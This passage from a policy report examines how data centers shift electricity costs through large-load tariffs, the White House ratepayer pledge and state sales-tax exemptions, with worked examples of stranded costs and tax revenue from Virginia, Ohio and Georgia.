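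Comparisons between states also miss costs that cross state lines. If a data center in Pennsylvania raises the capacity price by the same amount in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, a study that compares the two will find no effect. Watten and colleagues tried to measure such spillovers by adding up data centers in neighboring states, but the highway method failed for that measure, with an F statistic below 1. State comparisons would also miss a nationwide price rise, such as more expensive gas. Watten and colleagues think the gas effect was small, since data centers accounted for only about 2 percent of US gas use in 2024.

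Averages also hide local effects. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite an analysis that found wholesale prices up to 20 percent higher near data centers than in places more than 150 miles away, probably because the power lines into those areas were full. By contrast, the Californian utility PG&E says its grid is only 45 percent used and that each additional gigawatt of large customers could cut household bills by 1 to 2 percent. PG&E gains from selling more power, but the claim is plausible for a utility with high fixed costs and so much unused capacity. It also reports that growth in large customers has helped it cut rates four times in two years, although wildfire costs still add to its customers' bills.

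Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, whose work Beer and colleagues review, estimate that data centers could add 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to annual US inflation by 2030, and about twice that if construction of wind and solar farms slows sharply. The estimate is probably high because they assume that higher wholesale costs reach customers immediately and that regulators do nothing to shield households. Although the effect on national prices is small, price increases could still be painful in Ohio or Virginia.

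No statistical study of this kind yet covers the bills households are paying now. The newest data in LBNL's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (July 2026 update) end in 2025. In PJM, auctions have already set one component of bills, the capacity price, at $325 or more per MW-day through May 2029.

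## Tariffs, contracts and pledges meant to make data centers pay

Regulators can't undo the capacity prices that PJM's auctions have set through May 2029, but they can change the terms on which new data centers connect. Many now do this with a large-load tariff, which, unlike a special contract, is public and applies to every customer above a certain size.

### What each term covers

Peter Cappers, a researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, told Montana legislators in May that a data center may turn out smaller than planned, close early or go bankrupt. In each case, the unpaid cost has to fall on the data center, other customers or the utility's shareholders (Cappers 2026, *The Potential Costs of AI & Data Centers*). Utilities write the terms below to put more of that cost on the data center.

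| Term | What the data center agrees to | Risk it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Follow special rules above a set demand, often 25 megawatts (MW) | Very large customers paying under rules written for ordinary businesses |
| Contract length | Stay for a set number of years | Leaving before it has paid for much of the equipment |
| Ramp schedule | Reach full demand in agreed steps | New equipment sitting idle for years |
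| Minimum payment | Pay for a set percentage of the capacity it reserved | Using less power than it promised |
| Deposit or other collateral | Put up cash, a letter of credit or a guarantee | Bankruptcy |
| Exit fee | Pay some or all of the remaining minimum charges | Closing early |
| Upfront payment | Pay for its own connection at the start | Cancellation, and other customers sharing the cost of a line to one site |

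The terms depend on each other. A 15-year contract without a minimum payment only obliges the customer to pay for what it uses, and a minimum payment obligation is worth little if the developer goes bankrupt without having posted collateral. The utility also has a reason to favor minimum payments over upfront payments. Equipment that the customer pays for upfront stays out of the rate base, so shareholders earn nothing on it, whereas with a minimum payment the utility still makes the investment and earns its return.

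### How many tariffs there are

Berkeley Lab and the consultancy Brattle tracked 264 filings for their 2026 review and analyzed 55 of them, according to *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (Martucci, 2026). The American Public Power Association summarizes the main findings. The tariffs' size thresholds range from 0.3 MW to 150 MW. The median minimum contract is 12 years among tariffs proposed since 2025, up from five years in earlier ones. Minimum payments and collateral are now standard in the sample. Ramp schedules and exit fees are spreading, as are "hold-harmless" provisions, which are meant to show that existing customers are not subsidizing new ones.

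A narrower database lists 77 approved or proposed tariffs and service rules in 36 states as of March 2026 (Lindemann and Haynes, 2026, *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs*). State regulators approved 29 large-load tariffs in 2025, compared with 14 between 2018 and 2024.

These counts are a poor measure of how strong the tariffs are. When the energy research group RMI reviewed 65 of them, it found a minimum contract length in only 22, a minimum monthly payment in 24, an exit fee in 31 and collateral in 37. Pennsylvania's commission has proposed a statewide model tariff with a minimum payment of 80 percent but a contract of as little as five years. If equipment lasts 40 years and customers pay it off evenly, seven-eighths of its cost is still outstanding after five. The Pennsylvania model also includes an unusual annual contribution from each large customer to the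 utility's hardship fund. This is a small form of benefit-sharing, because the money goes beyond the cost of serving the data center.

### AEP Ohio and Dominion

AEP Ohio stopped signing up new data centers in March 2023 to study an expected 30,000 MW of new demand. The state commission approved a data center tariff in July 2025 and ordered the utility to end the moratorium. *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff*, by the law firm Vorys, sets out the terms. Dominion's new rate class for very large customers in Virginia, GS-5, starts January 1, 2027, and the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) gives its terms.

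| Term | AEP Ohio | Dominion (GS-5) |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Data centers adding more than 25 MW | Customers of 25 MW or more that use power steadily |
| Contract | Up to 4 years of ramp, then at least 8 years | 14 years, including up to 4 years of ramp |
| Minimum payment | Up to 85% of reserved capacity | 85% for lines and substations, 60% for power plants |
| Exit fee | 3 years of minimum charges, and only after the fifth year at full size | All remaining minimum charges |
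| Collateral | Stricter for customers without strong credit and large cash reserves | $1.5 million per MW, cut by up to 70% for strong credit |
| Reducing the reserved capacity | Up to 25%, if another customer takes it | 20% free, and 30% more if another customer takes it, with 3 years' notice |

The Ohio exit fee gives data centers no discount for leaving early. One that leaves after the fifth of its eight years at full size owes three years of minimum charges, exactly what it would have owed by staying. One that leaves sooner owes the minimum charges for every remaining year.

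A 1,000 MW data center in Virginia would give Dominion a deposit of $1.5 billion, or $450 million if it qualified for the full credit reduction. Suppose its minimum charges came to $238 million a year, or $3.3 billion over 14 years. The full deposit would cover only 45 percent of that, and the reduced one about 14 percent. Dominion returns a fourteenth of the deposit each year, so it covers the same share of the remaining charges throughout the contract. This hardly matters for a company as rich as Google, but when a developer borrows heavily and has one tenant, the credit review is the main protection against nonpayment.

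Customers in the Ohio case split unexpectedly between two rival settlements (PUCO, 2025). Microsoft, Amazon, Google, the Data Center Coalition and the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's energy group signed one. AEP Ohio, the state's consumer advocate, Walmart and the staff of the state commission, PUCO, signed the other, which the commission adopted. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association complained in *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) that nobody had analyzed whether the minimum payments would protect other customers, and that its own expert thought they might add billions in costs. It also quoted AEP telling investors that contractual minimums were helping to raise revenue.

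Higher revenue for the utility doesn't by itself cost other customers anything. The minimum payments lower their bills once the commission counts the money in a rate case, but until then the utility may keep it. The manufacturers are right that the tariff doesn't settle this. Virginia's commission similarly declined to decide how Dominion must treat exit fees in future rate cases. If Dominion doesn't have to subtract the fees from its revenue requirement, households could get none of the money even when a departing data center pays in full.

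The Virginia case also produced evidence about what data centers had been paying. In its cost study for 2024, Dominion calculated its return on the equipment serving each class of customers. It earned 6.28 percent from the customers who will move into GS-5, the lowest return from any class except outdoor lighting, and 20.75 percent from the other large customers in their old class. So the data centers had been contributing much less to Dominion's profits than similar businesses, relative to the cost of serving them. This seems to conflict with the state audit commission's 2024 finding that data centers paid their full cost. The two results may rest on different methods of dividing costs, and Virginia's regulator has told Dominion to propose new methods at its next review.

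The regulator went further on July 31, 2026, ordering Dominion to make new large customers pay upfront for the lines and substations that connect them directly to the grid. Google and Amazon had asked for voluntary payments, Utility Dive reported, but the regulator made them mandatory. The order also changed how customers share transmission costs, which cut the proposed increase in a typical household's monthly bill from $2.90 to $0.94. It did not decide whether data centers should also pay directly for bigger upgrades farther from their sites.

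### If the data center leaves

A utility has fixed costs of $1,400 million a year, including $400 million for equipment it built to serve a 1,000 MW data center. Households have a peak demand of 2,000 MW, other customers have another 2,000 MW, and the commission divides costs in proportion to peak demand. While the data center runs, it pays a fifth of the total, $280 million, and households pay $560 million.

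If the data center closes and owes nothing, the remaining customers split the $1,400 million and households pay $700 million of it. That adds $140 a year to the bill of each of the million households. The table shows how much different terms reduce this increase, assuming the commission credits the data center's payment to other customers.

| What the data center pays each year | Households pay |
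|---|---|
| Its $280m share, while it operates | $560m |
| Nothing after it leaves | $700m |
| 60% of its share after it leaves ($168m) | $616m |
| 85% of its share after it leaves ($238m) | $581m |
| The full cost of the equipment built for it ($400m) | $500m |

An 85 percent minimum removes most of the harm to households. They still pay more than the $500 million they paid before the data center came, because the minimum is a percentage of the data center's average share, not of the cost it added. Utilities that own power plants also don't usually get 85 percent on everything. Dominion's minimum for power plants is 60 percent, which is closer to the third row from the bottom, and plants are often the most expensive thing a utility builds.

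The data center's payments also end with its contract. Suppose the same data center signs a 14-year contract, with an 8 percent return and a 40-year life for the equipment. After 14 years, customers have paid off about a third of the equipment, which costs $293 million a year from then on, down from $400 million. If the data center then leaves, it owes no exit fee, and households pay about $647 million a year, $147 million more than if the utility had never built for it. New customers might take up the capacity, and probably would in a region where demand is growing. The loss would then be small.

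Critics of Dominion's terms have focused on the length of the contract. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, wanted 20 years instead of 14. Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Approve New Dominion Rates, Assign More Costs to Data Centers* reports the council's calculation that ratepayers would bear 61 percent of the cost of the grid upgrades after the contract ends. That is a plausible estimate of the unpaid cost, since a 40-year asset has 65 percent of its life left after 14 years. But it overstates the harm to other customers, because a data center that stays is one of those ratepayers, and under GS-5 its minimum payments continue for as long as it takes service.

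E3's analysis for CloudHQ is more reassuring. E3 (2026) calculates that if Dominion builds the equipment and the customer never arrives, GS-5 cuts the net cost to the system by about 86 percent compared with the old tariff. That is close to the result in the 85 percent row. E3 and Piedmont can both be right, because E3's figure covers the contract period, when all the protections apply, and Piedmont was describing what happens afterward.

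A state can reduce the interest customers pay on costs that are already stranded. One tool listed in the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) is securitization, which refinances the unpaid cost with lower-interest bonds that customers repay through their bills. Customers still pay for equipment they don't need. The survey also describes data centers as fairly insensitive to price. If that is right, commissions have room to demand longer contracts without driving projects away, whatever developers tell them about their electricity costs.

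### Bringing their own power

Some tariffs let or require a data center to supply part of its own electricity, which people in the industry call "bring your own generation." The company may build a plant on its site or contract to buy power from a new plant elsewhere. It may also pay the utility to build a particular plant, as Meta is doing in Louisiana.

A 2025 Utah law lets facilities that expect to need at least 100 MW within five years find their own power supply if the local utility can't serve them without major upgrades. AEP Ohio lets a data center reserve less capacity if it has on-site generators and equipment that automatically stops it from drawing more than it reserved. Without that equipment, the utility would have to build for the full demand in case the generators failed. *Leveraging Large Load Flexibility to Facilitate Access to Power While Protecting Customers*, a policy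 brief for state regulators, proposes a separate class for customers who agree to cut their use when told to and have batteries or generators to help them do so. These customers would connect sooner and pay less.

As with a separate capacity auction, other customers benefit only if the supply is new. In the Texas model, new gas plants beside the data centers nearly halved the rise in household costs.

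New supply doesn't remove every cost to other customers. A gas plant built at a data center may compete with the local utility for scarce turbines. Few data centers will want to disconnect from the grid entirely, so someone has to pay for the lines and reserve plants that back them up. A tariff that charges data centers only for the power they draw in a normal month would leave that cost with other customers.

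### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. Under the terms President Trump described in a proclamation, *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (Trump, 2026), the companies guarantee that their data centers won't raise household electricity costs. They will "build, bring, or buy" the generation they need and pay for all the grid upgrades that serve them. They will also negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay those rates "whether they use the electricity or not."

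Taken literally, the pledge goes well beyond any tariff described above. In the worked example, a data center that pays its $280 million share follows the usual rules, but households still pay $60 million more than before it came. To keep the guarantee, it would have to pay the full $400 million. A promise to pay whether or not it uses the electricity also implies a minimum of 100 percent, while Dominion's minimum for power plants is 60 percent. So a company that closed a Virginia data center early could comply with its tariff and still break its promise to the president.

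The Pledge has almost no legal force. The proclamation calls it national policy but sets no deadline, penalty or reporting duty, and assigns no agency to check compliance. The companies will "voluntarily negotiate" even their rates. The Associated Press' *Trump says deal on data centers will lower electricity costs* (2026) noted that the president offered few details at the signing. Later that month, Senator Rick Scott introduced a resolution that records the companies' promise, according to congress.wiki's summary, but the resolution has not advanced since.

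At a White House event on July 23, the administration added nearly 200 names to the ratepayer protection pledge (Merino 2026, *Trump expands ratepayer protection pledge*). Duke Energy signed that day, and North Carolina's governor and attorney general asked it to turn the promise into enforceable protections (McLaughlin 2026, *NC leaders push Duke Energy*). Their request was sensible because Duke could make the promise binding if it wanted to, by having its regulator write it into its rates.

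There is little evidence that signatories have complied with the Pledge. Meta's agreement to pay for seven more gas plants in Louisiana, signed the same month as the Pledge, fits its terms. So does Google's and Amazon's offer to pay for their connections in Virginia, though both wanted the payments to stay voluntary. These are individual deals, and companies were negotiating similar ones before the Pledge existed. Nobody can tell from public documents whether any signatory has kept household bills level, because that requires an estimate of what the bills would have been otherwise.

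Congress came closer to a binding rule in September, when the House passed a bill to limit cost shifts from data centers (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners expected the bill mostly to reinforce what states were already doing with tariffs, and doubted that the Senate would pass it before the November elections.

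### Company promises and the Irish alternative

Some companies made promises before the Pledge. In January 2026 Microsoft said it would ask utilities and regulators to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers. In February the AI company Anthropic promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centers need. Where new power plants weren't yet running, it said it would also estimate and cover the effect of its demand on prices.

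Anthropic's promise is the more interesting one because it covers wholesale prices. How much the company would pay depends on whose estimate it uses, since the industry-funded figure for PJM's first expensive auction is lower than the market monitor's. How to split either figure among dozens of data center owners would also be disputed.

Ireland, where data centers use more than a fifth of the country's electricity, sets conditions for connecting them to the grid. Under a policy its energy regulator published in December 2025, a new data center must provide generation or storage, on its site or nearby, to match the demand it requests, and that capacity must take part in the wholesale market. After a transition period, the data center must also cover at least 80 percent of its yearly use with new Irish renewable power. American tariffs make data centers pay for what the utility builds, while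 the Irish rule requires them to add supply that everyone can use. The rule is only a year old and does not apply to data centers that connected earlier.

### What the terms leave out

American tariffs also exempt many older data centers. Dominion's minimum payments don't apply to customers it was serving before 2016, and the 14-year contract and the deposit apply only to customers who sign in January 2027 or later.

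Regional transmission lines are mostly outside the tariffs as well. They are hard to trace to one data center, a difficulty that came up again in Google's deal with the utility AES Indiana, as reported by Paullin (2026), in *Are data centers really paying their share?*

The largest gap in these protections is the wholesale price of power. AEP Ohio delivers power that its customers buy from competing suppliers, so its tariff protects them from the cost of idle lines but not from higher prices in PJM's auctions. Dominion owns many of its plants, but Virginia's commission let it exclude PJM capacity costs from the minimum payment for generation. *Impacts of Large Loads on Electricity Rates*, by the grid engineers' group ESIG, identifies customers without long-term price protection as the most exposed. Those are mainly households in states whose utilities sold their power plants.

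A stricter tariff would not stop data centers from raising other customers' capacity bills. In the earlier auction example, 800 MW of data centers paid $240,000 a day for capacity and added $2.5 million a day to everyone else's bills. To leave the others no worse off, the data centers would have had to pay more than 11 times the market price, and no commission has the power to set such a charge for a market that covers 13 states. Only new supply, or a separate auction like the one PJM's monitor has proposed, would keep that $2.5 million off other people's bills.

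## Sales-tax exemptions and property-tax abatements

Utility regulators have been trying to make data centers pay more for the grid, but most states have been charging them less tax. The biggest tax break is the sales-tax exemption, which lets a company buy servers and other equipment without paying sales tax. Some data centers also get a property-tax abatement, which cuts the yearly tax on their land, buildings or equipment for a set number of years. In April 2026, 38 states had tax incentives specifically for data centers, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026).

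### How the deals are written

A company usually signs an agreement with a state agency, promising to invest a minimum sum and create a minimum number of jobs, normally at above-average pay. In return, the state gives it a certificate that lets it buy equipment tax-free. The terms for most of the states below come from *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* (Walczak 2026), a paper for the National Taxpayers Union. Alabama's come from *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd 2025), a University of Georgia study for Georgia's state auditors.

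| State | Minimum investment | Minimum jobs | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $150m, or $75m in distressed areas | 50, or 10 in distressed areas | To 2035, or up to 2050 for the very largest investors |
| Texas | $200m for the state tax, $500m for state and local | 20 or 40 | 10 to 20 years |
| Georgia | $250m in larger counties, $25m in the smallest | 25 or 5 | To the end of 2031 |
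| Illinois | $250m over five years | 20 | Up to 20 years |
| Ohio | $100m over three years | None, but a $1.5m payroll | Negotiated |
| Alabama (sales and property tax) | Tiers at $200m and $400m | About 20, negotiated | 10, 20 or 30 years, depending on the tier |

Nearly every new data center qualifies because legislators wrote most of these thresholds when data centers were far smaller, according to *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025), a report from the subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First. A campus with Hyperion's $50 billion budget would meet Virginia's investment threshold after spending 0.3 percent of that budget. Elsewhere the minimum ranges from $2 million in parts of Maryland to $450 million in Kentucky's largest counties, according to *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026).

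The exemption covers much more than servers. LeRoy and Tarczynska list racks, cabling, batteries, backup generators, cooling systems, security software and smoke detectors. Many states also exempt building materials, though Virginia excludes general building work. Some states, including North Carolina and Texas, exempt the data center's electricity as well, and Tennessee taxes it at a reduced rate.

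Virginia's exemption, like those in most states, also covers equipment bought to "upgrade, supplement, or replace" the original equipment. LeRoy and Tarczynska found that no state caps how much one company can save or how much the program can cost in a year. Georgia now charges data centers a tenth of the normal tax on $15 million of purchases a year, which comes to $90,000 at a 6 percent rate.

Clawbacks, which let a state recover the tax, mostly apply to companies that miss the thresholds. A company in Virginia can use the exemption immediately but has to repay the tax it saved if it hasn't met its targets by an agreed date, generally within three years. Georgia gives companies seven years and can demand a bond of up to $20 million, which a company forfeits if it invests too little. These terms protect a state if a project fails, but they don't limit the cost of the exemption if a project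 succeeds and keeps growing.

### Property-tax abatements and payments in lieu of tax

Property tax usually goes to counties, cities and school districts, so they often negotiate the abatement themselves. The simplest abatement is a lower rate. Virginia localities can tax data center computers at a lower rate than other business property, and some have cut theirs sharply to attract the industry. JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission, calculated that the same $150 million of equipment would bring in $10.8 million in property tax over five years in one county and $0.4 million in another.

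Other places use a payment in lieu of taxes. Typically a public authority takes legal title to the property, which removes it from the tax rolls, and leases it back to the company for an agreed yearly payment. Suppose a company would normally owe $20 million a year in taxes on a data center and agrees to pay $5 million a year instead. Over 20 years, the locality gives up $300 million. In return it gets predictable revenue, which has some value because servers lose their taxable value quickly. But if the company later doubles the size of the campus, the payment stays at $5 million unless the contract ties it to the property's value.

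Industry representatives often defend the sales-tax exemption by citing property tax. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia's sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026), an executive at the data center company Equinix says the exemption moves tax from the state to the local level. This is partly true, since replacing old servers with new ones raises their taxable value again, while the state collects no sales tax on the purchase. It is much less true where the county has also abated its property tax. Microsoft said in January 2026 that it would stop seeking local tax breaks, after several Georgia agencies had given it tens of millions of dollars' worth.

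### The tax on $10 billion of servers

The sales tax is 6 percent in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. A company that buys $10 billion of servers there would normally owe $600 million, with $430 million going to the state, $100 million to the locality and $70 million to the region. The state's exemption certificate cancels all of it, including the local and regional shares.

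If the company replaces the servers after five years at the same price, it saves another $600 million, for a total of $1.2 billion. A 20-year exemption would cover the first purchase and three replacements, saving $2.4 billion. Companies that train the most advanced models may replace chips every three years, in which case the exemption would cover seven purchases and save $4.2 billion. Later savings are worth less in today's money. At a 5 percent discount rate, the second $600 million is worth about $470 million when the data center opens. Even so, most of the value of a long exemption comes after the company has met its investment and job targets.

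By then the state gets less in return. JLARC found that most of the economic benefit comes during construction, so it suggested a partial exemption after 2035. A 1 percent state tax would have raised about $160 million in fiscal 2023. On the $10 billion of servers, it would raise $100 million each time the company bought a new set, and the company would still avoid most of the regular sales tax.

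### What the exemptions have cost

Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centers cost the state $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, about 16 times the annual cost the state had projected a few years earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks. Some States Are Balking*. Companies reported saving $1.94 billion in state, local and regional tax that year on $33.2 billion of equipment, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), but nobody audited their numbers. Axios' *Watchdog* (2025) reported that data centers received at least $2.7 billion from fiscal 2015 to 2024, more than half of Virginia's spending on economic incentives.

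Other states have had similar surprises. The table compares an early estimate of the cost with a later one for the same fiscal year.

| State and fiscal year | Early estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2022 | $81m | $411m |
| Texas, 2025 | $130m | $1.0bn |
| Georgia, 2026 | $327m | $2.5bn |

Texas made its two estimates 23 months apart, and now expects its exemptions to cost $1.7 billion in 2030. Georgia changed its figure within a year. The Georgia total covers two programs and includes local tax, while Justice and Shepherd expected the main program alone to cost $625 million in 2026, excluding local tax. In Illinois, the cost grew from $10 million in 2020 to $371 million in 2023. The state's annual report then stopped giving a figure, according to Good Jobs First, as reported by Hong. Washington State had expected to lose $53.3 million a year between 2015 and 2019, and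 lost more than $117 million in 2023, according to ProPublica. Microsoft received more than 65 percent of the savings since 2018.

Good Jobs First found 14 states that disclose nothing about what their data center tax breaks cost: Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Mississippi, Missouri, North Carolina, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Utah. Louisiana's residents may therefore never learn what the rebate on Hyperion's servers costs them. Good Jobs First argues that most of these states are breaking a national accounting standard that requires governments to report tax abatements. That argument depends on counting a sales-tax exemption as an abatement, which is reasonable when a company signs an agreement to get it. Some states have a legal reason not to disclose. Indiana told its legislature in 2024 that it could not publish a total without revealing an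 individual taxpayer's affairs, because too few companies had claimed the exemption.

### Why the forecasts failed

The cost of these exemptions can grow quickly, mainly because nobody has to approve the spending each year. A legislature that offers grants sets aside a sum, and the program stops when the money runs out. An exemption costs whatever the companies buy multiplied by the tax rate. Exempt purchases in Virginia rose from $21.7 billion to $33.2 billion in a single year, and the cost rose with them. The Commonwealth Institute, which wants the exemption ended, notes in *Virginia's Data Center Tax Debate* (2026) that legislators first expected it to cost about $2.1 million a year. When they extended it in 2016, they expected it to cost $56.6 million in fiscal 2021. Early forecasters had little chance of predicting the growth, because ChatGPT did not yet exist and a server full of AI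 chips costs many times more than the servers they had in mind.

States also didn't know how much the exemption was costing them. An exempt company makes no tax payment for the state to record, and until 2022 many data centers in Virginia reported only enough investment to show they had met the threshold. Virginia's estimate of the cost for fiscal 2022 rose fivefold after the state began collecting full reports and changed its method. So some of the apparent increase in cost had happened before anyone measured it.

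The savings are also hard to predict because they go mostly to a few companies, and a state's total changes when one of them changes its plans. Five companies received 82 percent of Virginia's exemption in fiscal 2023, according to JLARC figures cited by the Commonwealth Institute. Ohio signed an agreement with an Amazon subsidiary in 2014 that could last until 2055. The state first estimated its cost at $77 million, but an opponent of the deal told Bloomberg Government that it could cost 20 times as much.

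### Would the data centers have come anyway?

These totals measure how much tax companies avoided. They equal the states' loss only if every data center would have come, and bought the same equipment, without the exemption. Economists call this the but-for question, because it asks what would have happened but for the subsidy. A state loses sales tax on the data centers that would have come anyway. It gains other taxes, such as income tax, from those that came because of the exemption:

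> net gain = (share that came because of the exemption × other taxes they all pay) − (share that would have come anyway × exempted tax)

The most widely used estimate of the first share is 90 percent, from JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019). Virginia's tax department still uses it, and Georgia used it in a 2022 evaluation. JLARC calculated that the exemption was worth 21 percent of data centers' operating costs over 20 years, then looked up that percentage on a scale that an economist had drawn up from incentives across the country. On that scale, a 21 percent saving brings in up to 90 percent of the investment. The estimate is therefore not based on observing companies' decisions. JLARC acknowledged that the method ignores other reasons for choosing a site and that nobody can verify executives' motives.

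The 21 percent looks too high for this purpose. A tax of about 6 percent can't add 21 percent to a budget that includes the servers, so the calculation must leave out most of the spending on equipment. In 2024 JLARC estimated that a typical data center costing $250 million to $325 million to build and equip would save $9 million to $15.5 million at the start, or about 4 to 5 percent. Savings of that size could still determine which of two similar sites a company chooses, and data center companies told JLARC that they do, though the companies had an interest in saying so.

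Justice and Shepherd got a much lower figure. They had records for 34 data centers that had used or applied for Georgia's exemption, and a database of data centers in all 50 states, including those announced or under construction. Using a statistical model that accounted for neighboring states' exemptions, they attributed 30 percent of construction in Georgia to the exemption and estimated that the rest would have happened anyway. Many announced data centers never open, so the model may have measured companies' plans better than their actual investment. But it uses evidence about where companies build, which the 90 percent estimate does not. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation, which supports the exemption, estimated that ending it would cut data center investment in Ohio by about a third. Because a study for state auditors and one from a business lobby both found an effect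 near 30 percent, that figure is a better starting point than 90 percent.

An exemption's effect on a state's budget depends on how many data centers came because of it. JLARC's 2024 report estimated that Virginia gets back 48 cents in state revenue for each dollar it exempts, down from the 72 cents that VACo, the association of Virginia's counties, reported from the 2019 study. If 90 percent of the data centers came because of the exemption, the state would never have collected 90 cents of that dollar, so it gave up 10 cents to gain 48, a net gain of 38 cents rather than a loss of 52. If the share is 30 percent, the state gave up 70 cents to gain about 16.

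The exemption looks better when local taxes are counted. The Virginia Department of Taxation estimates that investments made in fiscal 2024 and 2025 will bring in $1.72 billion of state tax and $3.63 billion of local tax over five years. The companies reported $3.23 billion of exempted tax on those investments. The table applies the formula to these figures, on the assumption that the exempted tax has the same state, local and regional shares as in Loudoun County.

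| Share that came because of the exemption | State budget | Local and regional budgets | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +$1.3bn | +$3.2bn | +$4.5bn |
| 50% | −$0.3bn | +$1.4bn | +$1.1bn |
| 30% | −$1.1bn | +$0.4bn | −$0.7bn |

On these numbers the exemption pays for itself overall if it brought in more than about 38 percent of the data centers. The state needs 57 percent to break even, and local governments need only 20. This helps explain why county officials defend an exemption that state budget writers want to end. (The department's own calculation, at 90 percent, shows a gain of only $1.25 billion, because it subtracts the exempted tax even on data centers that it assumes would never have come.)

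The revenue estimates could be too high or too low. The department counts taxes from about 22,000 jobs that it thinks data centers support elsewhere in the economy, though many of those workers would have found other jobs. It also leaves out any local tax breaks. But it stops counting after five years, and owners pay property tax on a building for much longer.

Georgia's state budget does worse. Justice and Shepherd expect the state to forgo $625 million in 2026 and get back $51 million, a net loss of $574 million. That figure is too large because it includes tax on data centers that they think would not have come without the exemption. If we count forgone tax only on the 70 percent they think would have come anyway, the loss is about $386 million, before any gain to local governments.

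The exemptions look better when measured by income and output, as their defenders prefer. In Cardinal News (2026), the columnist Dwayne Yancey used JLARC's 2025 comparison of Virginia's incentives to argue that legislators should be careful about ending this one. JLARC found that every $1 million of exempted tax produced $6.1 million of extra personal income and 84 jobs. State grants did better, with $15.1 million and 137 jobs, but every other kind of tax incentive did much worse. These figures depend on what share of the data centers came because of the exemption. If the share is 30 percent instead of 90, the $6.1 million falls to roughly $2 million. Justice and Shepherd, who did use 30 percent, still found that each forgone dollar added $2.86 to Georgia's economy, compared with $1.32 if the state had collected the money and spent it on public services. This favors the exemption, although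 part of the $2.86 is profit that goes to shareholders outside Georgia.

### Competition between states

Both estimates of the share could be right if they apply to different situations. A state that ended its exemption while its neighbors kept theirs might lose a lot of investment. If all states ended theirs together, each would lose much less, because companies would have nowhere cheaper to go.

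Suppose a data center would pay $600 million in sales tax and $300 million in other taxes in either of two states, and that State A is a slightly better site. With no exemptions, the company builds in State A, which collects $900 million. If State B offers a sales-tax exemption, the company plans to build there instead to save $600 million. State A then matches the offer, and the company returns to State A, which collects $300 million. Officials in State A can truthfully say that they would have lost the data center without the exemption, but if neither state had offered one, State A would have had the same data center and collected $600 million more.

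Virginia's legislature created a narrow exemption in 2008 while trying to win an Apple data center, which went to North Carolina, and broadened it in 2010 partly to compete with North Carolina. JLARC counted 34 states with an exemption by 2024 and four more with no sales tax, so an exemption gives a state little advantage over most others.

Supporters of exemptions cite the states that don't offer them. California and New Jersey were the only states with major data center markets and no exemption, and JLARC noted that both markets were small for their locations. Walczak adds that California has 11.7 percent of the existing data centers in the seven leading states but only 3.7 percent of the planned ones. Tax probably explains some of this, but California also has some of the country's most expensive electricity. A case in Ohio suggests that tax is often not decisive. In December 2025 the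 state gave the developer Crusoe a 50 percent exemption for a site in Springfield. A local official called it a major factor in the company's decision to choose Springfield over sites in Texas, Wyoming and elsewhere, although Texas and Wyoming offer qualifying data centers a full exemption from state sales tax.

### Are the exemptions subsidies at all?

Walczak argues that a data center exemption is ordinary tax policy. Economists broadly agree that a retail sales tax should fall on the final purchase by a consumer. If it also falls on what businesses buy to make their products, the tax accumulates at each stage of production, which economists call pyramiding. Suppose a service sells for $100, including $40 for the cost of servers. With a 6 percent sales tax, the customer pays $6 in tax. If the servers are also taxed, the company pays $2.40 on them and raises its price to $102.40, and the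 customer pays $6.14 in tax. The total tax is $8.54, but only $6.14 appears on the receipt.

States already apply this principle to factories. Walczak counts 41 states that automatically exempt manufacturing machinery, without requiring jobs or investment, and only two that do the same for all data centers. Texas's manufacturing exemption is worth $11.5 billion a year, and hardly anyone calls it a subsidy. JLARC, which has no stake in the matter, wrote that the data center exemption is consistent with the usual treatment of business equipment. Taxing equipment can also heavily burden a firm with thin margins. Walczak cites his own earlier model, in which a $1 billion data center earning $33 million a year would pay about $9.7 million a year in sales tax on replacement equipment.

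This is the best argument for the exemptions, and it is persuasive as a principle of tax design. The actual laws follow it less closely. A neutral rule would cover every business that buys a server. In Virginia, a company that spends $5 million on a server room pays the tax, while Amazon does not. Walczak would fix this by making the exemption automatic for all data centers. The case for taxing only the final sale is also weaker when there is no taxable final sale. Web searches are free, and Walczak acknowledges that many business purchases of cloud services are untaxed. He estimates that free services make up only about 15 percent of data centers' output, but he calls that figure imprecise.

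Walczak goes too far when he writes that the rapid growth of data centers has not cost Ohio any revenue. If some of them would have come anyway, Ohio collected less than it would have without the exemption. Calling the exemption good tax policy is an argument that the revenue is worth giving up, but a state that needs the money still has to find it elsewhere.

### The reversals of 2026

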